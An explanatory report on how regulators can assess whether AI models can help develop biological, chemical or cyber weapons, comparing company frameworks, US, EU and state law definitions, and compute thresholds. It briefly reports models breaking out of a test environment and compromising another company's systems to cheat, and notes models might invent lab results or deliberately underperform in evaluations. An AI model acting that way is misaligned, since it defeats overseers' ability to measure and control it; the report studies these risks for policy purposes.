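# How a regulator can decide whether an AI model is able to develop dangerous technologies

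## What it means for an AI system to develop a dangerous technology

High-risk technology development means an AI system creating, or substantially helping to create, a technology that can cause mass harm. The usual examples are biological weapons, chemical weapons and tools for cyber attack. The phrase has no established legal meaning, and laws and company policies each use their own wording. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, found similar inconsistency across AI risk research, with writers using one word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

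Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies train them on very large amounts of data, which enables them to do many kinds of task. A model can become useful for making weapons even if its developer did not intend it to. A model good enough to help a chemist or a security engineer may also help someone who means harm, and a regulator may want to know whether a model has reached that point before the public can use it.

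### From an answer to a whole project

To see what "help" can mean in a harmless project, suppose a detergent maker wants a new enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, to break down grease in cold water.

At the least, a model can supply known information, such as which families of enzymes act on fats and what chemists have published about them. All of this may already be in libraries, but the model sorts it and fits it to a beginner's question. A model can also solve problems that come up along the way. If a protein turns out inactive, for example, the chemist can describe what happened and the model can propose likely causes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that models can now provide some of this "tacit knowledge", which people usually acquire only at the laboratory bench.

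Design goes further, because the model proposes an enzyme that nobody has made. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or organisms, already do this. Many of their designs fail, so someone still has to make and test the candidates. Finally, a model could run the project largely alone by choosing candidates, sending orders to an automated laboratory, reading the measurements, revising the design and repeating these steps until something works. Models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision are called AI agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, agents can already speed up protein research by automating the cycle of design and testing.

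How much a contribution matters depends on who receives it, so information isn't necessarily safer than the other contributions in this range. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's money, skills, materials and staff as a ladder towards it, to which AI adds rungs. The detergent maker already has chemists, tanks and suppliers, so it may lack only a good design. A student with a laptop could do almost nothing with the same design, but might gain a lot from patient help with basic technique.

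The steps that a model cannot carry out also differ by field. A model cannot supply materials or a laboratory, so physical obstacles remain in biology, and far larger ones remain in nuclear work. Cyber operations take place entirely on computers, so a model can carry out most of the steps itself.

If a model only supplies information, a person has decided to build the dangerous technology, but that may not be true if the model runs the project alone. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, separated these cases when they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. One category covered people using AI as a weapon or to make one. Another, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covered possible harm through misuse, through a model acting against human intentions, or by accident. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a biological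 weapon plausibly belongs in both categories, and high-risk technology development also spans both. On average, the experts put the chance of dangerous capabilities causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5% if nobody takes further precautions. This figure summarises the panel's beliefs, and there is no record of past accuracy to support it.

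### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

A regulator needs different evidence to determine what a model can do, what it tends to do, what its safeguards let users obtain, and how much risk results. People often confuse these four questions.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy: a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. A model could be competent to design the cold-water enzyme and still give a useless answer to a vague request. So if a model repeatedly designs working enzymes, it has the capability, but repeated failures may only mean that nobody has prompted or tested it in the right way. Ruling out a capability, which means showing with enough confidence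 that the model lacks it, is much harder than finding one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general could not yet rule out capabilities.

A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety assessment of one model, uses the term "unsafe propensities" for tendencies that emerge without being explicitly taught and that conflict with the model's intended use or safety standards. In the enzyme project, a model that invents laboratory results to please the chemist has a bad propensity, regardless of its skill with enzymes. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' scores for unsafe tendencies with their rankings on a widely used measure of general language ability and found the two largely unrelated. The comparison did not measure weapons-related skill, but it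 is reason enough not to infer a model's propensities from its abilities, or its abilities from its propensities.

Misuse requires no bad propensity, since an obedient model may do what a malicious user asks. Other incidents involve propensity as well. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, obtaining information that helped them cheat on the test. This required both the skill to break in and a propensity to do so without being asked.

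Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model that could give it. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter its inputs and outputs. If a developer blocks all questions about enzymes on its public chatbot, users get no help with them, but the underlying model is as capable as before. Somebody who tests only the public version measures capability and safeguards together, and a refusal may show only that the filter works. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest that evaluators may need versions without safety training, even where the public has only monitored access. The distinction between capability and safeguards matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model offline, where the developer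 can't monitor its use.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. If dust from the new enzyme irritated factory workers' lungs, the risk would depend on how many plants made the enzyme and whether their staff wore masks, which a regulator could not learn by examining the model. The risk from a weapon also depends on facts outside the model, including who wants the weapon, what materials they can get and how well the defences work.

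A regulator can begin with a model's capabilities, even though much of what it takes to develop a dangerous technology lies outside the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) supports this with the rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a propensity to act against human intentions). The rule is deliberately pessimistic. A regulator can use it to decide how much protection a model needs, but not to estimate how likely harm is once that protection is in place.

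### Why someone has to test the trained model

No one can calculate what an AI model will be able to do from its design, as an engineer can calculate a bridge's load from the drawings. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and any resulting skill with enzymes is a by-product that no programmer wrote in. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". The amount of computation used in training is known, and regulators use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, but they cannot tell from it whether a model can design a protein.

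Developers try to forecast what a model will be able to do. Shevlane and colleagues recommend studying smaller models before a large training run, though they note that some capabilities appear only at greater scale. Developers can also watch for precursors, which are lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a developer might expect a model to troubleshoot enzyme experiments before it can design enzymes, and plan to pause once it troubleshoots well. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can currently show rigorously that capabilities appear in a given order, or that the gap between them is long enough to test the model in time.

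One round of testing at the end of training is also not enough to determine what a model can do, because the results depend on the testers' effort as well as on the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed markedly better when prompted to work through a problem in steps. Outside groups have since reportedly found greater cyber ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured, just by giving the models better supporting software.

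Elicitation is the work evaluators do to draw out a model's abilities. An evaluator who asks a model a single question about a cold-water enzyme may reach the opposite conclusion from one who gives the same model protein databases, design software and fifty attempts, and trains it further on related problems. How much elicitation is enough depends on the risk. To assess misuse, evaluators must draw out at least as much ability as a determined malicious user could. To assess the risk of a model acting on its own, they would have to come close to the true limit of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that evaluators have done this, partly because a model might deliberately underperform.

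### Uplift, baselines and proxy tasks

Even a well-elicited capability may add little to what people can already do. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the baseline, which is the tools and knowledge they have without it.

A model's measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. In a hypothetical trial, 60 beginners try to make the enzyme, 30 with a new model and 30 with only the internet. Eighteen of the first group succeed and 12 of the second, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. If the second group also had last year's model and 17 of them succeeded, the same new model's uplift would be about 3 points.

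Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, and developers do not all choose the same one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reserves its lowest cyber rating for a model that does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models. This baseline rises as open-weight models improve, so each new release can add almost nothing beyond it even as the help available to attackers grows from year to year.

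The assessment also depends on whether success means writing a sound plan or carrying it out in a laboratory. CSIS cites studies in which AI helped non-experts with the writing but made no significant difference to the laboratory work. Standard practice is still developing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, and is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027.

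Evaluators can seldom run the real experiment for weapons, because it would be dangerous and might break national law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills as a harmful task. Bengio and colleagues give making pharmaceuticals and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. The enzyme project could also be a proxy task, since a beginner has to follow a procedure, keep materials clean and work out why an attempt failed.

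Proxy tasks are possible because the knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. This also makes regulation difficult, because suppressing every skill a weapon-maker could use would suppress much of medicine and computer security. For example, AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown software flaws and produced 11 patches, but an attacker could have used the same flaws.

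As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if success on the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another route that avoids the skills the proxy tests, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous. Success on the proxy is also weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because a model that gets beginners through the enzyme project may be no help with materials that are harder to obtain or handle.

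### The 2023 list and the people who test

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, proposed that developers test models for nine dangerous capabilities. Such a test, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. The nine included cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, the ability to spread copies of itself, and "weapons acquisition". This last item covered getting hold of existing weapons and helping to build new ones, with help ranging from practical instructions to scientific discoveries that would make novel weapons possible. The definition that Saeri and colleagues later gave their experts includes eight of the nine capabilities, omitting only long-horizon planning.

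Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies tying safety measures to such tests later in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

Developers run many of the tests themselves. They know how the model works and have access to parts of it that outsiders do not, but they also have a product to sell. Some buy tests from specialists. The cyber assessment in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, is based on 50 hacking challenges from the security company Irregular. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts the methods into automated tests, experts acting as attackers, and trials that compare people with and without the model. It criticizes evaluators for often disclosing too little for anyone else to check their work. Some of that secrecy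 is justified because a detailed weapons test can help someone make a weapon.

Governments have set up testing bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The American body, part of NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through voluntary agreements with companies and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its position is insecure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and whose staff were reporting to the White House.

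A testing institute of this kind can advise developers, but a voluntary agreement gives it no power to compel them. Regulators hold that power where it exists, but they may have to judge a model largely on measurements that its developer made or paid for. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require every developer to list the assumptions behind its tests and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop where the justification falls short.

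## Defining the capability a regulator is looking for

A regulator can judge a developer's tests only after deciding what the tests should look for. A usable definition is narrower than "the model can help someone make a weapon", which is also true of a chemistry textbook. It specifies which harm counts, whose ability the model raises and by how much, whether the technology already exists or would be new, and what the regulator compares the model with.

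Whether a model meets the definition can depend on which users the regulator considers and which older tools it compares the model with. Suppose a model helps trained biologists considerably but beginners hardly at all, and is only slightly better than last year's models. It doesn't meet a definition about beginners, and it may meet one about experts only if the regulator compares it with the tools of several years ago.

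### Who writes the definitions

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a class of models, "dual-use foundation models", by what they could do. These were large models, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. For example, a model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

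California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a risk rather than a capability. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not say how capable a model must be to create this risk, but large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess their own thresholds for it.

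New York's legislature first set a different threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. It replaced that law in 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027 and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. It adds that a fall in share value is not property damage, so such a loss cannot make an incident catastrophic.

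The European Union also leaves much of the task of defining capabilities to developers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) sets out how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter on dangerous capabilities, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's examples of such risk, quoted in ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, include lowering the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. Developers that sign the code divide each risk into tiers. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, they must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

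The most detailed definitions are therefore the companies' own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A regulator in any of these places may be checking a model against a threshold that its developer set.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of creating a new or legally regulated threat without human intervention. In cyber security, a model reaches High if it removes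 bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with that potential. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could then do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of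 perhaps a few hundred specialists.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". Each level is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. In the September 2025 wording that METR quotes, a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add to expected harm "at severe scale".

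Some of these texts changed in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. The previous version covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and its higher threshold concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes. The current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one concerns help for any well-resourced team that could realistically pose a threat. Anthropic revised that threshold again in May. Google DeepMind's updated announcement (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains from April 17, 2026.

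The US government took another approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order does not define "covered frontier model", its term for the models it applies to. The order gave agencies until August 1 to define the term and to develop a classified benchmarking process that would identify such models by their cyber capabilities. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

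### Comparing the definitions

The financial thresholds for harm differ by a factor of more than a hundred. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 200 people would meet California's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's, although OpenAI's other safety measures also cover lesser harms. Anthropic's novel threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A test showing that a model is below a company's threshold may therefore not settle whether it meets the legal definition. Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

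The companies specify whose ability matters by naming a kind of person or group, but California's law does not. Its phrase "expert-level assistance" describes the help but not the person receiving it. An expert might learn little from expert-level help, while less polished help might bring a beginner close to developing a dangerous technology. Microsoft's policy, also in METR's survey, raises another difficulty because its High level covers both an expert developing a new threat and a moderately skilled person developing a known one. A High rating could therefore rest on either finding, and evaluators would need different participants to test for each.

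Most of the definitions describe the size of the model's contribution with words such as "substantially", "significantly" or "meaningfully". In the hypothetical enzyme trial described earlier, 18 of 30 beginners succeeded with the model and 12 of 30 without it. Two evaluators could accept those numbers and still disagree about whether six more successes are significant. Anthropic's novel threshold is more concrete, because evaluators can ask what the specialist would have done and whether the model can do it instead. Google DeepMind's measure, additional expected harm, is less exact than it looks, because calculating it requires an estimate of how many people would try, which can't be obtained by testing the model.

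Known and new technologies call for different tests. For a known threat, experts can list what the work requires, and evaluators can choose proxy tasks to match. No such list exists for a technology nobody has made. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 cover both kinds without separating them, so an evaluator who tested only for known weapons would leave part of each definition untested.

Developers have the most room to make a model look harmless when they choose the baseline. OpenAI compares its High level with the tools of 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. For new weapons, Anthropic compares a model with the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's baseline has no generative AI. A fixed baseline does not rise as models improve, but it becomes less informative because every capable model eventually exceeds it, and the comparison then can't show what a new release adds.

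SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude information that the public could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot point to a competitor's chatbot to show that its own adds nothing. The exclusion also applies only to information, so it probably does not cover help such as suggesting why a particular experiment failed, which a textbook cannot provide even if it contains every fact the model uses.

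| Definition | Harm | Whose ability | Contribution | Known or new | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Non-experts, for CBRN weapons | Substantially lowers the barrier to CBRN weapons | Either | None stated |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Anyone | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons that contributes materially to the harm | Either | Public information from sources other than foundation models |
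| New York RAISE Act (2026 text) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons | Depends on the developer's tiers | Depends on the developer's tiers | Depends on the developer's tiers | Depends on the developer's tiers |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | People with a basic technical background | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create a threat | Known | Tools available in 2021 |
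| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | As for High | Experts, or the model working alone | Enables an expert to develop a threat, or completes the whole process | New; also known regulated threats if the model works alone | Existing tools, such as those of 2021 |
| Anthropic, non-novel | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | People with a basic technical background | Significant help | Known | None stated |
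| Anthropic, novel | Damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Well-resourced teams | Replaces a world-leading specialist | New | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN (September 2025 wording) | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Either | No generative AI |

### Deciding which skills belong in a definition

Regulators also need a way to decide which skills are dangerous enough to define. CSIS proposes counting a skill as dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger is significant if weakening the constraint lets more people cause the harm, or lets them cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or in ways that are easier to hide.

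A model that explains uranium enrichment well does not meet this test for an ordinary user, who still has no centrifuges or nuclear material. It might meet it for a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry, where missing know-how could be the main constraint. CSIS wants evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has. It then wants them to identify which bottleneck the model eases, how much difference this makes, which physical and human obstacles remain, and whether the same skill would help defenders.

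This test is a good way to avoid mistaking an impressive skill for a dangerous one. But the evaluator still has to make the hardest judgements, which are about what counts as "materially" and "credible". The test also measures how close an actor is to causing a harm, not how bad the harm would be, so a regulator has to add a minimum severity.

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which capabilities to track most closely. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to harm, and tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, and it must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

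The requirement that a capability be measurable is sensible for a company deciding where to spend its effort, but a regulator that adopted it would ignore any danger nobody had yet built a test for. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by also studying "research categories", including help with nuclear and radiological weapons, without setting full thresholds for them. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable could also exclude damage that builds up slowly.

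Some of the most explicit reasoning about what to include comes from Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Karnofsky observed that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. A "tripwire" is a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly protections, and the paper proposes six:

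- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons;
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective;
- raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of top intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
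- automating or greatly speeding up AI research itself.

To qualify, a capability had to pose a plausible risk of very large damage, such as a realistic chance of losses above $100 billion, and it had to be something that might emerge fairly soon. It also had to need protections that are difficult to build. If protections are easy to build, a developer can add them when the danger appears, so there is less reason to commit to them years ahead.

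Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to be specific enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run and base decisions on, even if it would be difficult and costly. For the non-expert weapons tripwire, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If nobody can describe a test that would settle whether a model meets a draft definition, the definition is probably too vague. Karnofsky calls his list of tripwires a sketch, based on conversations with experts and rough damage estimates, and thinks the case for the two cyber tripwires is weaker than for some of the others.

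### Four hard cases

A software company might use a model to find and repair flaws in its own products, but an attacker needs the same skill. Both Executive Order 14110 and OpenAI's High level could cover such a model if it can exploit flaws as well as find them. For Karnofsky's tripwire, finding them is enough. SB 53 could fail to cover the model even if a criminal used it, because its cyber clause applies only when the model attacks without meaningful human supervision. The clause does not apply if a person uses the model to find a flaw and then directs the attack.

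Karnofsky doubts that finding and exploiting software flaws is a major risk in itself, because software makers may repair most of the flaws first. The danger is that models find serious flaws faster than defenders can repair them, which depends on the defenders' speed as well as on the model. Any developer could avoid a definition that excluded "defensive" models by describing its model that way, so it makes more sense to define the skill without regard to the user's purpose and to consider the benefits to defenders when deciding who may have access.

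A narrow biological design tool may be dangerous to some extent and still fall outside most of the laws. Executive Order 14110 covered only models with tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that were useful across a wide range of contexts. The California and New York laws cover only models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The EU's code is for general-purpose models. A tool that only designs proteins would not meet these conditions, regardless of what its designs could do.

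CSIS describes researchers who used specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so the same tools would give a beginner very little but could help a well-equipped laboratory more. G42, an Emirati technology company, acknowledges in its safety policy, quoted by METR, that there is less research on how to evaluate such tools. A general-purpose model could also operate a design tool for a user. Under SB 53, the question would then be whether the general model "materially" contributed to the harm or only passed instructions to other software.

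A model whose main strength is AI research does not fit the CSIS test, because there is no particular harm or actor to specify. It weakens the constraint on how fast all other capabilities arrive. SB 53 has no category for this capability. Karnofsky includes AI research partly as an early warning for automated research in other fields, and OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds for it. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of AI improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

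Anthropic's threshold covers research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, including weapons development, but for now the company tests only for AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. A regulator concerned with what models contribute might well count such a case. The threshold is also hard to apply. When Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version, it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it wanted.

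Suppose that a model gives a small group expert help in designing a new kind of drone weapon, and the group uses the weapon to kill 60 people. The deaths exceed California's threshold, but the incident falls outside the state's definition because the weapon is not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, the model did not act unsupervised, and nobody lost control of the model. Anthropic's research threshold mentions weapons development, but it applies only when models automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, leading research teams. Executive Order 14110 could have covered the model, because it applied to any task that posed a serious risk to security, and the words "such as by" showed that its list of examples was not complete.

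### Closed lists and general clauses

The drone case supports a general clause, which covers any sufficiently serious danger whether or not anyone has named it. General-purpose models acquire skills their developers did not plan, and the lists mostly contain dangers that were familiar when the lists were written. The lists can also be slow to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but that review does not include the list of harms. New York's oversight office may recommend changes to any part of its law, but its first report is not due until 2028.

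With a closed list, developers know what they have to test for. California's instructions for its yearly review favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. "A serious risk to security" meets none of these conditions. An evaluator can't prepare a test for every possible danger, and two regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either misreading the law. A broad clause could also cover much ordinary dual-use research. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, too short to show how officials would have limited its open wording.

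A closed list and a general clause can work together if they have different consequences. The list could determine what every developer has to test before release, and the clause could give the regulator grounds to investigate when evidence of another danger appears. The regulator could then use criteria like OpenAI's to decide whether to add that danger to the list. It would have to drop the condition that a test already exists, since developing one would be part of the investigation.

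## Setting thresholds for closer examination and for action

A regulator that has defined a dangerous capability still cannot test every model for it, because thorough testing is expensive and developers release far more models than a testing body could examine. The regulator therefore first uses a simple measure, usually the amount of training computation, to select models for closer examination, and evaluators then test those models. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for a stated response, the developer has to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release.

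The first-stage filter has to use a number that developers know early and outsiders can check, even if it is a weak indicator of danger. The capability threshold has to track danger much more closely, since crossing it may keep a product off the market. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends attaching only light, provisional requirements to crude measures and saving more burdensome ones for better measures. Other regulators already use two stages. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

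### Compute as a filter

Some rules set thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ for models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶.

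One Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would take about a thousand chips to reach the EU figure in a year, ten thousand to reach the American one, and ten to reach the biological one. Heim and Koessler estimate that, assuming cheap chip rental, the computing for a 10²⁵ training run costs roughly $7 million and for a 10²⁶ run $70 million. At the same price, 10²³ operations would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

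Neither the EU nor the US figure determines whether a company may release a model. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the US executive order, companies had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of adversarial tests.

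Compute suits this limited purpose. A developer can calculate it before training from the planned size of the model and its data set, and a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. It is also hard to cheat, because with a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A developer could more easily cheat on a particular benchmark by lowering the model's score without making it much less capable. Because compute is expensive, most small companies and academic groups would fall below the threshold.

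But compute is an indirect measure of danger. In general, more compute makes a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction makes it more capable, and greater capability makes it riskier, but each of these relationships is imprecise. Researchers have found tasks on which larger models did worse, and others on which ability seemed to jump suddenly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

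A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ operations, so the American threshold applied only to future models, while the EU's already covered several of the best existing ones. The compute behind notable models was then growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. At that rate, a threshold set above every existing model soon covers ordinary ones. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that any compute threshold needs a procedure for updating it. Regulators might lower the threshold because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute, or raise it if there is evidence that models just above it are harmless.

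### What the filter misses

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) rejects the idea that danger rises with the compute used to train large language models. It cites the Ukrainian military's use of models that run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model trained on chips that complied with US export limits. The DeepSeek case is better evidence against limits on chips than against limits on training compute, and laws on general-purpose AI were not written for military tools like the Ukrainian systems. Still, both cases support the broader objection that a compute threshold misses some harmful systems and catches some harmless ones.

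Gupta and Reddie would rely instead on regularly updated tests of weapons-related ability. These would be more accurate, but a regulator would have to test a model before deciding whether it needed closer examination. The US government has moved partly towards such tests with the classified cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

Narrow biological design tools are harder to filter by compute. According to Heim and Koessler, they generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need, and their ability depends much more on the quality of their data. Researchers have done little work on how that ability grows with compute. A threshold low enough to catch the dangerous tools could also cover many laboratories with harmless ones. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all.

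A regulator could instead filter these tools by what they do. The *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the European arm of the American research institute RAND, builds on an earlier index that rated such tools by their potential for misuse. Experts have to judge each tool, which takes more work than counting operations, but the ratings address the risk that concerns the regulator.

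Models can also improve after the main training run, through further training on chosen examples or better supporting software. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU threshold, but after these improvements it could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold.

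A recital in the AI Act suggests counting the compute used in later training, but in 2024 this was usually about 1% of the compute used in the main run. Including it therefore barely changed the total, even when the later training greatly improved the model. The share may be larger for newer models, and Heim and Koessler allowed that the main run might become less important. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a modified version of a covered model if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, but a developer can improve a model greatly with far less compute and money.

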